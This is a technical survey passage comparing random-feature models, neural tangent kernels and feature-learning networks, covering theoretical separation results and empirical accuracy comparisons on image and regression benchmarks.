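Yehudai and Shamir's *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks* uses a linear example to show how fixed directions limit a model. The target is w\*·x for a unit vector w\* in d dimensions, which a model that trains its direction can fit with one neuron. The random-feature model is a weighted sum of wᵣ·x for fixed random directions wᵣ. With d/2 directions, their weighted sum always lies in a random subspace of half the dimension, which on average misses half of the squared length of w\*. Yehudai and Shamir prove that the squared error is almost certainly at least ¼.

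The same holds for the target σ(w\*·x), a single ReLU neuron. For Gaussian inputs and a trained neuron of the correct length at an angle θ to w\*, the mean squared error is 0.68 at 90°, 0.39 at 60°, 0.12 at 30° and zero at 0°. The error falls steadily as the neuron turns towards w\*, so gradient descent can reduce it from almost any starting direction. Yehudai and Shamir, and Ghorbani and colleagues, all cite earlier proofs that gradient methods learn single neurons efficiently.

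The earlier theorems on width showed that the fixed-feature models can only approximate this neuron with polynomials of limited degree. Ghorbani and colleagues conclude that both models keep a nonzero error at any width that is a fixed power of d. The Hermite coefficients of ReLU determine the sizes of these errors. If the width is well above d but well below d², the random-feature model misses everything above degree 1, which is 27% of the target's variance. The hidden-layer tangent model also fits degree 2 and misses 3.3%.

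ReLU has no part of degree 3, so the error next falls at degree 4. In the limit of large d, reaching degree 4 takes about d³ neurons for the hidden-layer tangent model and d⁴ for random features, or 1 million and 100 million if d = 100. The separation is therefore real, but the hidden-layer model's remaining error is small for this target.

Ghorbani and colleagues extend the argument to smooth, non-polynomial functions of a few fixed directions. A two-layer network can approximate such a function with a number of neurons that does not grow with d, while both fixed-feature models still have nonzero error when their width is polynomial in d. They expected gradient descent to find these networks in some cases but knew of no general proof.

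An experiment by Chizat and colleagues supports this expectation. They trained a network of 50 neurons on 1,000 examples to learn a sum of three ReLU neurons in 100 dimensions. They controlled how lazy the training was by changing the standard deviation of the initial weights. As the standard deviation increased, the test error rose until it levelled off at the error of the linearised network. In a two-dimensional version with small initial weights, the trained neurons lined up with the three target neurons. With large initial weights, the network also fitted the data, but its neurons barely moved.

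### When the number of features becomes exponential

Yehudai and Shamir prove a stronger lower bound for a different kind of target. Their neuron is σ(w\*·x + b\*), where the input is Gaussian, w\* has length d² and the bias b\* is at most about 6d³ in size. If a sum of r fixed features with coefficients uᵢ has a mean squared error of at most 1/50, then

r · maxᵢ |uᵢ| ≥ exp(cd)/(48d²)

for a constant c > 0. Either the number of features or the largest coefficient must therefore be exponential in d. Yehudai and Shamir conjecture that the restriction on the coefficients is unnecessary. They add that gradient methods would in any case need very many steps to reach exponentially large coefficients.

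The proof uses a triangle wave, which zigzags between −1 and 1. When w is a long random vector, the wave applied to w·x oscillates so quickly that any function chosen in advance has an exponentially small average correlation with it. A sum of many features with moderate coefficients therefore cannot approximate the wave. About 6d² ReLU neurons with the same direction and different biases add up to the wave, so at least one of them must be hard to approximate.

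Two steps in the published proof need correction. The proof gives the wave a mean square of at least d, but the wave stays between −1 and 1 and has a mean square of about ⅓. The proof also adds up the squared errors of the approximated neurons as if the errors were uncorrelated. Correcting both steps changes only powers of d, so the exponential bound still holds if the length of w\* is increased to order d³.

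The theorem requires very high accuracy. For d = 100 and no bias, a neuron with a weight vector of length d² has a mean square of 5 × 10⁷, so an error of 1/50 is less than a billionth of it. This is why the theorem is compatible with Ghorbani and colleagues' polynomial widths. The best polynomial approximation of degree k to a ReLU neuron has a relative squared error of order k^(−3/2). A fixed relative accuracy therefore requires a fixed degree and a number of features polynomial in d, though the power of d may be large. The accuracy that Yehudai and Shamir require becomes stricter as d grows, so the required degree grows too.

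The results also differ in what they fix before drawing the features.

| Result | Target neuron | Features | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghorbani and colleagues | any fixed direction, length 1 | random features or hidden-layer tangent features | nonzero error at polynomial width, for coefficients of any size |
| Yehudai and Shamir, structured features | any fixed direction, with some bias | functions of a random linear transformation of x | exponential width or coefficients |
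| Yehudai and Shamir, general features | some direction that depends on the feature distribution | any distribution, including tangent features | exponential width or coefficients |

The general theorem covers the hidden-layer tangent features because they contain the coordinates of x as well as the random projections wᵣ·x. It doesn't require the features to be independent, so it can also cover deeper networks. Ghorbani and colleagues describe its target as chosen by an adversary who knows the hidden weights, but in the published theorem w\* depends only on the distribution of the features, not the particular draw. For tangent features with weights from a rotation-invariant distribution, symmetry extends the result to every direction, because rotating the coefficients changes the largest one by at most a factor of √d.

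### Three training regimes with quadratic neurons

*Limitations of Lazy Training of Two-Layers Neural Networks* (Ghorbani, Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari, 2019) uses quadratic neurons, which allow exact formulas for comparing random features, hidden-layer tangent features and full training. The inputs are standard Gaussian, the activation is σ(z) = z², and the target is x·Bx, where B is a symmetric matrix with eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … in decreasing order of size. Data is unlimited, and each model may also fit a constant.

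Let ‖B‖² be the sum of the squared eigenvalues, let ρ = m/d be at most 1, and let

T = (λ₁ + … + λ_d)²/(d‖B‖²),

which lies between 0 and 1. As a fraction of the target's variance, the smallest possible errors for large d are

- 1 − ρT/(1 + ρ) for random features,
- (1 − ρ)² + ρ(1 − ρ)T for the hidden-layer tangent model,
- (λ²_{m+1} + … + λ_d²)/‖B‖² for the best network with m neurons.

The formulas differ because each model can produce a different set of matrices. Random features give weighted sums of m fixed matrices wᵣwᵣᵀ. For a target with T close to zero, these sums capture almost nothing until m is of order d². The tangent model multiplies each fixed factor wᵣ·x by a trainable factor bᵣ·x. It can match B except on the directions perpendicular to every wᵣ, which make up a fraction 1 − ρ of the dimensions. A fully trained network can produce any symmetric matrix of rank at most m, so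 it can keep the m largest eigenvalues and omit the rest.

For d = 100 and m = 50, the large-d formulas give these errors:

| Target | Random features | Hidden-layer tangent model | Best network |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁² | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Half the squared coordinates minus the other half | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Sum of all squared coordinates | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Feature learning helps most when a few directions dominate the target. For example, the fully trained network does much better on x₁², which depends on one direction. When the target depends equally on all directions, there are no special directions to find. The tangent model can then have a lower error than the best network of the same width, because each of its neurons contributes a matrix of rank up to two.

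A network with a frozen last layer can avoid the tangent model's error on x₁² if its hidden weights move far enough to leave the lazy regime, so freezing that layer does not cause the error. If B has no negative eigenvalues, a network with every output weight frozen at 1 can produce the best matrix of rank m. Finding that matrix is a factorisation problem without bad local minima, and gradient flow reaches the solution from almost every starting point.

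Once m reaches d, both the tangent model and the fully trained network can fit every quadratic target exactly. Random features need d(d + 1)/2 neurons to do the same. When d = 100, that is 5,050 neurons with one trainable weight each, about half the tangent model's 10,000 trainable weights. The tangent model has more weights because different choices of its vectors bᵣ can give the same function.

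### A gap in the number of examples

Wei, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Regularization Matters*, construct a classification task in which a kernel model, whose features are fixed, needs many more examples than a trained network, even at infinite width. The first two coordinates of each input are (±1, 0) for label +1 and (0, ±1) for label −1. The other d − 2 coordinates are random signs that carry no information about the label.

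Four ReLU neurons solve the task exactly, because the label equals

|x₁| − |x₂| = σ(x₁) + σ(−x₁) − σ(x₂) − σ(−x₂).

Wei and colleagues prove that with at most d² examples, every function of the form Σᵢ βᵢk(x, xᵢ) has a classification error above some positive constant, with high probability. The label also equals the quadratic function x₁² − x₂², which helps explain this result, because kernels need about d² examples to learn a quadratic target in the earlier theorems on the sphere.

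The kernel has one term for the hidden layer and one for the last layer, and the bound holds for every relative scale of the two. Making either term negligible therefore does not help. The bound also holds for every choice of coefficients βᵢ, so better regularisation or early stopping does not help either.

For a network that minimises the logistic loss with a weak penalty on the squared weights, Wei and colleagues bound the classification error by a constant times √(d/n). Their bound grows with the total squared length of the weights times the length of the inputs, divided by √n. The four-neuron solution has a total squared length of 8 in any dimension and the inputs have length √(d − 1), which gives the √(d/n) rate. For d = 1,000, the kernel's error stays above a constant up to a million examples, where √(d/n) is about 0.03.

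Fixed features are inefficient here because a kernel doesn't favor the informative directions. Wei and colleagues explain that concentrating on a few of infinitely many random features would require a very large RKHS norm. The same obstacle applies to Sernau's proposal to let the last layer select its features.

The bound for the network applies to the global minimum of the regularised loss, which ordinary gradient descent may not find. Wei and colleagues prove that a noisy form of gradient descent finds it in a polynomial number of steps for infinitely wide two-layer networks, but their proof requires a smoothness condition that ReLU does not satisfy. The lower bound for kernels is therefore more complete than the guarantee for trained networks.

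### When random features are enough

All these separations assume a fixed input distribution. In *The Power of Random Features and the Limits of Distribution-Free Gradient Descent*, Karchmer and Malach (2025) study learning that must work for every input distribution, and random features are much more competitive in that setting.

Their theorem concerns a model with p weights, trained for T steps of stochastic gradient descent on batches of b examples. The algorithm clips each entry of the gradient to between −1 and 1 and rounds it to a multiple of c. Suppose that bc² is at least of order log(Tp/δ), and that training reaches an expected squared loss of at most 1/10 for every target in some class and every input distribution. Then, for any probability distribution over the targets, there is a distribution of random features such that, for most targets and for every input distribution, some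 linear combination of the features has a small expected classification error. The number of features is at most a polynomial in Tp/c².

The proof has four steps.

1. Gradients of limited precision give no more information than approximate averages over the data. An algorithm that uses only such averages can therefore do the same job with about Tp of them.
2. A class that is learnable in this way cannot contain too many nearly uncorrelated functions. Their maximum number, the statistical query dimension, is at most of order Tp/c².
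3. If this dimension is small, a random feature has a reasonable chance of predicting most targets slightly better than guessing.
4. Boosting, a method for combining weak predictors, turns many such features into an accurate linear combination.

The theorem does not imply that the initial features of a standard network are good enough, because it lets the distribution of the features depend on the class of targets and on how likely each target is. The proof builds its features from other targets in the class. The theorem also allows a small share of targets to be exceptions, and it shows that a good linear combination exists without showing how many examples are needed to find it.

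A polynomial number of features can also be impractically large. The proof bounds the number of features by roughly the 24th power of the statistical query dimension. For Tp = 10¹⁰, b = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, the condition on precision allows c to be about 0.17, ignoring constants. The bound is then about 10²⁷⁷ features.

The limit on precision is essential. If c is below 1/(8b), gradient descent can simulate any efficient learning algorithm, according to an earlier result by Abbe and colleagues. It can then learn parity functions, which indicate whether a chosen subset of bits contains an odd number of ones, for every input distribution. Small collections of random features cannot represent most of these functions. With b = 1,000, the simulation result requires c below 0.000125, so neither result covers the range between 0.000125 and 0.17.

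Karchmer and Malach therefore interpret their theorem as a limit on gradient descent when nothing is assumed about the inputs, not as a recommendation to replace neural networks with random features. The theorem does not contradict the separations for single neurons or for Wei and colleagues' task, because it requires success on every input distribution, and success on Gaussian inputs or on one classification problem is not enough.

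## Comparisons on real data and finite networks

In theory, the random-feature kernel suits smooth targets, and the tangent kernels suit targets that change quickly between neighbouring inputs. Nobody knows in advance how smooth the target is for a set of photographs, so only experiments can show which kernel predicts better. On standard image benchmarks, their accuracies usually differ by no more than about one percentage point, and the random-feature kernel is more accurate more often.

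### The two kernels on CIFAR-10

Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020), in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, compared the kernels on CIFAR-10, using 45,000 images for training, 5,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing. The architectures were a three-layer fully connected network and two eight-layer convolutional networks. Before the last layer, one of the convolutional networks flattens its feature maps into a vector, and the other averages them over all positions (pooling), so its output depends little on where an object appears.

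The table gives test accuracies in percent. The tangent kernel in this study is the full one, which includes the last layer. Whitening rescales the images to spread their variation more evenly over directions, and augmentation adds shifted and mirrored copies of the training images.

| Architecture | Images | Full tangent kernel | Random-feature kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | standard | 58.3 | 58.6 |
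| Fully connected | whitened | 59.7 | 59.7 |
| Fully connected | whitened and augmented | 61.5 | 62.4 |
| Convolutional, flattened | standard | 66.8 | 66.7 |
| Convolutional, flattened | whitened | 69.8 | 69.4 |
| Convolutional, flattened | whitened and augmented | 70.5 | 73.2 |
| Convolutional, pooled | standard | 77.0 | 78.0 |
| Convolutional, pooled | whitened | 83.2 | 83.5 |
| Convolutional, pooled | whitened and augmented | 83.7 | 84.8 |

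The tangent kernel is slightly ahead for the flattened convolutional network without augmentation, and behind or level everywhere else. Differences of a few tenths of a point are too small to rank the kernels, since 0.3 points is 30 test images. The largest gap, 2.7 points, comes from the augmented runs, where Lee and colleagues left the regularisation at zero instead of tuning it for each kernel.

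Architecture matters far more than the choice of kernel. Switching from the fully connected to the pooled network adds about 19 points on standard images, whichever kernel is used.

Lee and colleagues found the same tendency on CIFAR-100, Fashion-MNIST and a collection of small regression tasks. This may be surprising, since the tangent kernel corresponds to a fully trained network and the random-feature kernel to one with only its last layer trained. Earlier studies had mostly evaluated the tangent kernel without the random-feature kernel. Lee and colleagues recommend trying the random-feature kernel first, because it also needs about half the memory and computation.

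A fair comparison depends on tuning the regularisation separately for each kernel and on using enough numerical precision. The smallest eigenvalues of these Gram matrices are so small that rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic can exceed them, which happens at around 10,000 examples for the pooled network.

### Digits, clothing and depth

Bietti and Bach compared the kernels of fully connected ReLU networks at several depths on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They trained on 50,000 images, tuned the ridge regularisation on another 10,000 and averaged over five such splits. Their tangent kernel also includes the last layer.

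| Layers of weights | MNIST, random-feature | MNIST, full tangent | Fashion-MNIST, random-feature | Fashion-MNIST, full tangent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.60 | 98.49 | 90.75 | 90.65 |
| 3 | 98.67 | 98.53 | 90.87 | 90.62 |
| 4 | 98.66 | 98.49 | 90.89 | 90.55 |
| 5 | 98.65 | 98.46 | 90.88 | 90.50 |

In every row, the random-feature kernel correctly classifies 10 to 38 more of the 10,000 test images. Bietti and Bach suggest that these tasks are relatively easy, with smooth target functions, so the kernel with the faster eigenvalue decay has the advantage.

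The gap widens with depth on both data sets. This may be because the random-feature kernel makes up a smaller share of the full tangent kernel in deeper networks, so the two have less in common.

The Laplace kernel, which has the same function space as the full tangent kernel with biases, reached 98.39% and 90.38%. In 2020, Geifman and colleagues also found that the Laplace and tangent kernels perform almost identically on real data.

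Neither of these studies tests the hidden-layer tangent kernel alone, and its accuracy cannot be inferred from the accuracy of a sum of kernels that includes it. The closest evidence is the 2020 Fashion-MNIST experiment by Ghorbani and colleagues, in which finite-width random-feature and hidden-layer tangent models had similar accuracy on the original images. A direct test would take little computation for fully connected networks, because subtracting the random-feature kernel from the full tangent kernel leaves the hidden-layer kernel.

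### Kernels against trained networks

How the kernels compare with ordinary trained networks depends on the architecture. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (Arora et al., 2019) introduced an efficient algorithm for computing the tangent kernel of convolutional networks exactly. On CIFAR-10, this kernel was 10% more accurate than earlier kernel methods of this type, but 6% less accurate than the corresponding finite network.

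Lee and colleagues found a gap in the same direction for pooled convolutional networks a year later. The finite network reached about 80.5% with a small learning rate and no regularisation, while the two kernels reached 77% and 78%. The order was reversed for fully connected networks, where a finite network reached 46% to 48%, depending on its parameterisation, and both kernels were above 58%.

The fully connected network is less accurate than the kernels mostly because of its random initial function f₀, which the kernel predictions do not contain. Subtracting f₀ raised the network's accuracy by more than five points, to between 52% and 53%. Averaging the outputs of 64 networks with different initial weights raised it to about 58%, the same as the kernels. An average of pooled convolutional networks reached 84% to 85%, well above both kernels on the same images, and randomness does not explain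 this advantage.

The kernels' lead over finite fully connected networks also depends on training without augmented data. With augmentation, a larger learning rate, a penalty on the squared weights and early stopping, the finite network reached 69.4%, while the better kernel reached 62.4%. Part of this gap came from computational limits. Augmentation enlarges the Gram matrix, so Lee and colleagues had to split the data into batches and average the resulting predictors.

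Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples*, removed that restriction by spreading the computation over many machines. They expanded the CIFAR-10 training set twentyfold, to a million images, and solved the full regression problem. The table compares their test accuracies with those of finite networks trained on augmented data.

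| Architecture | Infinite-width kernel, 2023 | Finite network |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 64.1 | 69.4 |
| Convolutional, flattened | 81.3 | 85.6 |
| Myrtle (convolutional with pooling, ten layers) | 91.2 | 96.0 |

The finite networks are still ahead by four to five points in each row. The 91.2% was the highest published accuracy for a pure kernel method at the time.

In some comparisons, however, kernels match or outperform finite networks. When Adlam and colleagues trained the Myrtle kernel on 1.6 million synthetic images resembling CIFAR-10, it classified 89.1% of the real CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 89.0% for a standard residual network trained on images from the same synthetic collection. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the kernel reached 44.7% accuracy without augmentation, between the published results for two modern networks (43.1% and 45.4%). In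 predicting the biological activity of molecules, a kernel for graph-structured data had an average precision of 0.265, compared with 0.202 and 0.227 for simple finite graph networks and 0.301 for the best method at the time.

In the molecular task and a similar one on proteins, Adlam and colleagues used an automatic search to choose between the random-feature and tangent kernels, along with other settings. They did not compare the two kernels directly.

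### When learned features make predictions worse

A kernel can beat fully connected networks even after averaging removes most of the random error of single networks. Petrini, Vanden-Eijnden and colleagues (2022), in *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks*, averaged the predictions of feature-learning networks about 1,000 neurons wide over different initialisations. They compared these averages with a classifier based on the full tangent kernel, again with the last layer included. The kernel had the lower test error on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10.

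Their explanation is that feature learning can leave a network with too few distinct neurons. With small initial weights or a weak penalty on the weights, training pulls the neurons of a two-layer network into at most on the order of n directions, where n is the number of examples. The trained function is then a sum of about n ReLU neurons, each with a sharp kink. A kernel predictor is also a sum of n terms, but each term averages over infinitely many neurons and is therefore smoother.

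The difference affects how fast the error falls as n grows. Petrini and colleagues consider random target functions on the sphere in d dimensions whose mean squared change over a small distance D is of order D^(2s), so a larger s means a smoother target. They predict a squared error of order n^(−β), with

β = min(2(d − 1) + 4ν, 2s)/(d − 1) for a kernel,

β = min(d + 2, 2s)/(d − 1) for a two-layer network that learns features.

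Here ν is 1/2 for the full tangent kernel and 3/2 for the random-feature kernel, the same exponents that determine their eigenvalue decay. For a very smooth target, such as a constant, the second number in each minimum is no longer the smaller one, which leaves these values of β:

| Input dimension d | Feature learning | Full tangent kernel | Random-feature kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
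| 3 | 2.5 | 3 | 5 |
| 5 | 1.75 | 2.5 | 3.5 |

(For random features at d = 2, the paper also mentions a rate of n⁻⁶, which conflicts with its general formula.)

The case d = 2 shows where such rates come from. The inputs lie on a circle, with gaps of about 1/n between neighbouring training points. Between its kinks, the tangent kernel's predictor is close to a parabola and differs from a smooth target by about the square of the gap, so its squared error is about n⁻⁴.

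For rough targets with s at most (d + 2)/2, all three methods have the same β. The derivation in higher dimensions relies on an unproved assumption about the high-frequency part of the predictor, but simulations with the tangent kernel and with trained networks agreed with the predicted rates. The tangent kernel's value of ν comes from its hidden-layer term, so freezing the last layer should not change the kernel's rate.

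Because images are not random functions on a sphere, Petrini and colleagues looked for directions in which an image classifier should be smooth. They chose small deformations, since slightly stretching or bending a picture rarely changes what it shows. They measured how much a predictor's output changed under smooth deformations that moved each pixel by about one position, and divided this by the change under random noise of the same size. On all three data sets, the ratio was consistently lower for the tangent kernel than for the networks that learned features. This supports their explanation but does not prove it, because the experiment did not vary smoothness independently of the other differences between the two kinds of training.

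Feature learning also had a benefit in these experiments, because the networks learned to ignore uninformative pixels near the edges of the images. For fully connected networks, the loss of smoothness outweighed this benefit.

By contrast, Chizat and colleagues found in 2019 that convolutional networks used in practice lose accuracy as their training becomes lazier. The Myrtle network's lead over its kernel is consistent with this. Petrini and colleagues note that the best convolutional architectures often start out sensitive to deformations and become more stable as they learn features. They left open why learning sparse features makes these networks smoother but fully connected ones less smooth.

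### Freezing the last layer of an ordinary network

All the networks in these comparisons trained their last layer. In *Fix Your Classifier*, Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2018) fixed the final layer of standard classifiers, except for a single trainable scale factor, and found little or no loss of accuracy on most tasks. In *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021) fixed the final layer to a symmetric arrangement with equal angles between the classes, also without losing accuracy.

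Counting weights makes this less surprising. The fully connected network in the CIFAR-10 experiments has 2,048 neurons in its last hidden layer and ten outputs, so its last layer holds 20,480 weights, less than 0.2% of the total. The hidden layers can also compensate for a fixed last layer. Suppose a fully trained network computes Vh(x), where h(x) lists the last hidden activations and V holds the last-layer weights. A network with fixed weights V₀ computes the same outputs if its activations h′(x) satisfy

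V₀h′(x) = Vh(x).

For each input, this is a set of ten equations with 2,048 unknowns, which normally has many solutions, although ReLU activations cannot be negative, which rules some out. The lower layers still have to learn to produce such activations, but the fixed last layer rarely prevents the network from producing the target outputs.

Nothing in this argument keeps the hidden weights near their initial values. A network with a frozen last layer is lazy only if its width, scaling and training procedure make it so, and ordinary training often violates these conditions. Lee and colleagues describe two ways in which this happens:

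- **Learning rate.** Below a critical learning rate, a wide network follows its linearisation. Somewhat above it, the weights leave their initial region and settle where the loss surface is flatter.
- **Weight penalty.** The usual penalty on squared weights pulls them towards zero, whereas ridge regression with the tangent kernel penalises their distance from the initial weights.

These choices can change the accuracy substantially. For the flattened convolutional network in the parameterisation used in theory, combining a weight penalty with early stopping raised the accuracy from 61% to 76%, compared with 67% for both kernels on the same images. Lee and colleagues trained all the layers here, but neither the penalty nor early stopping depends on training the last layer.

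Hoffer and colleagues showed that trained hidden layers can work well in practice with a fixed output layer. Their result gives no evidence about the accuracy of the hidden-layer tangent kernel, which describes the same architecture under much more restrictive conditions.

### Linear probing and fine-tuning

The same choice of which layers to train arises with pretrained models, but these start with useful features. Linear probing trains only a new last layer on top of a pretrained network. Mathematically, it is the random-feature model with learned features in place of random ones.

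Bachmann, Hofmann and Lucchi (2022), in *Generalization Through the Lens of Leave-One-Out Error*, compared pretrained features with random ones. They took four image networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and trained only the top layer on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. They did the same with randomly initialised copies of the networks. The table gives test accuracies in percent, averaged over five training sets.

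| Network | Pretrained features | Random features |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 67.2 | 37.7 |
| AlexNet | 57.6 | 24.2 |
| VGG16 | 56.6 | 29.3 |
| DenseNet161 | 72.5 | 51.7 |

Pretraining adds 21 to 33 points, far more than the differences between the random-feature and tangent kernels on CIFAR-10. The models in both columns have fixed features, so fixed features don't explain why the values in the second column are so low.

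Because the features are fixed, the accuracy can also be estimated without a test set. The leave-one-out error is the average error on each training example when the model trains on all the others. For kernel ridge regression with regularisation γ, a single fit is enough to compute it, because the error on the omitted example i is

(yᵢ − f(xᵢ))/(1 − Aᵢᵢ), with A = K(K + γI)⁻¹.

This estimate came within two points of the test accuracy for all four networks, with pretrained and with random features.

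Full fine-tuning also trains the layers below. If J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of h(x) with respect to the lower weights, the tangent kernel at the pretrained weights is

(h(x)·h(x′)) I + V J(x) J(x′)ᵀ Vᵀ,

a matrix with one row and one column per class. Linear probing uses only the first term. Full fine-tuning adds the second, which is the hidden-layer term, and freezing the last layer during fine-tuning would leave only that term.

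As in a randomly initialised network, the second term is zero if V is zero, and with a larger V, smaller changes to the features correct the same errors.

*Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (Tomihari and Sato, 2024) uses this split to explain why linear probing followed by full fine-tuning often works better than either alone. Probing gives the model a last layer that already predicts well. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, it also increases the norm of V, which reduces how much the features change during fine-tuning. Tomihari and Sato found that the larger norm can also make the model's confidence scores less reliable, but rescaling the outputs can correct this.

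As with training from random weights, the formula stays accurate only while the weights move little.

### The 2025 objection to the kernel as a stand-in

*Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks* (2025) tested whether wide trained networks give the same errors as their tangent kernels, whereas the CIFAR-10 experiments compared kernels and networks by accuracy. It concluded that the equivalence does not hold well in practice. Each of its 50 trials drew 1,000 inputs in 15 dimensions and used two thirds of them for training. The networks had one or two hidden layers of 10,000 neurons, and the tangent kernels included the last layer.

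| Method | Root-mean-square error, one hidden layer | Two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.207 | 0.192 |
| Full tangent kernel with biases | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| Random-feature kernel | 0.063 | 0.064 |

The study bases its conclusion on three observations. The networks had about three times the error of the kernels, a second hidden layer helped the networks but not the kernels, and the random-feature kernel, despite describing an untrained network, did as well as the tangent kernel.

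The last observation is not evidence against the theory, because regression with the random-feature kernel describes a network with a trained last layer, not an untrained one. The similar errors on CIFAR-10 and MNIST also show that two kernels can perform alike without either being wrong.

The comparison of depths is also uninformative, because the study drew its labels from a Gaussian process whose covariance was the tangent kernel with one hidden layer. Regression with that kernel is then the best possible predictor on average, so a second hidden layer could not have improved it. This choice of labels also favours the kernels over the networks.

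The threefold gap is more serious, and the random initial function f₀ cannot explain it. If a network starts with the variances assumed in the kernel, the covariance of f₀ is one of the terms in the tangent kernel. The error variance from f₀ is then at most that of the kernel predictor, so the total error cannot exceed √2 × 0.063, or 0.089.

Unfinished training is a likely cause. The network with one hidden layer made 3,000 passes over the data with a learning rate of 0.002. If it followed the tangent kernel, training would multiply the error along an eigenvector of the Gram matrix with eigenvalue λ by about exp(−6λ), or exp(−12λ) if the loss has no factor of ½. The kernel's squared error, 0.004, implies that the smallest eigenvalue is at most about 0.004. Along the corresponding eigenvector, training would remove less than 5% of the error.

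The experiment shows that a network with 10,000 neurons can still be far from its kernel's predictions after thousands of passes at a small learning rate. It does not refute the theorem, which assumes that the network is trained to convergence. Lee and colleagues had a similar problem in 2020 with the linearised version of their pooled convolutional network. After more than ten million steps, its training accuracy was still below 90% and its test accuracy was about 70%, compared with 77% for the infinite-width tangent kernel.
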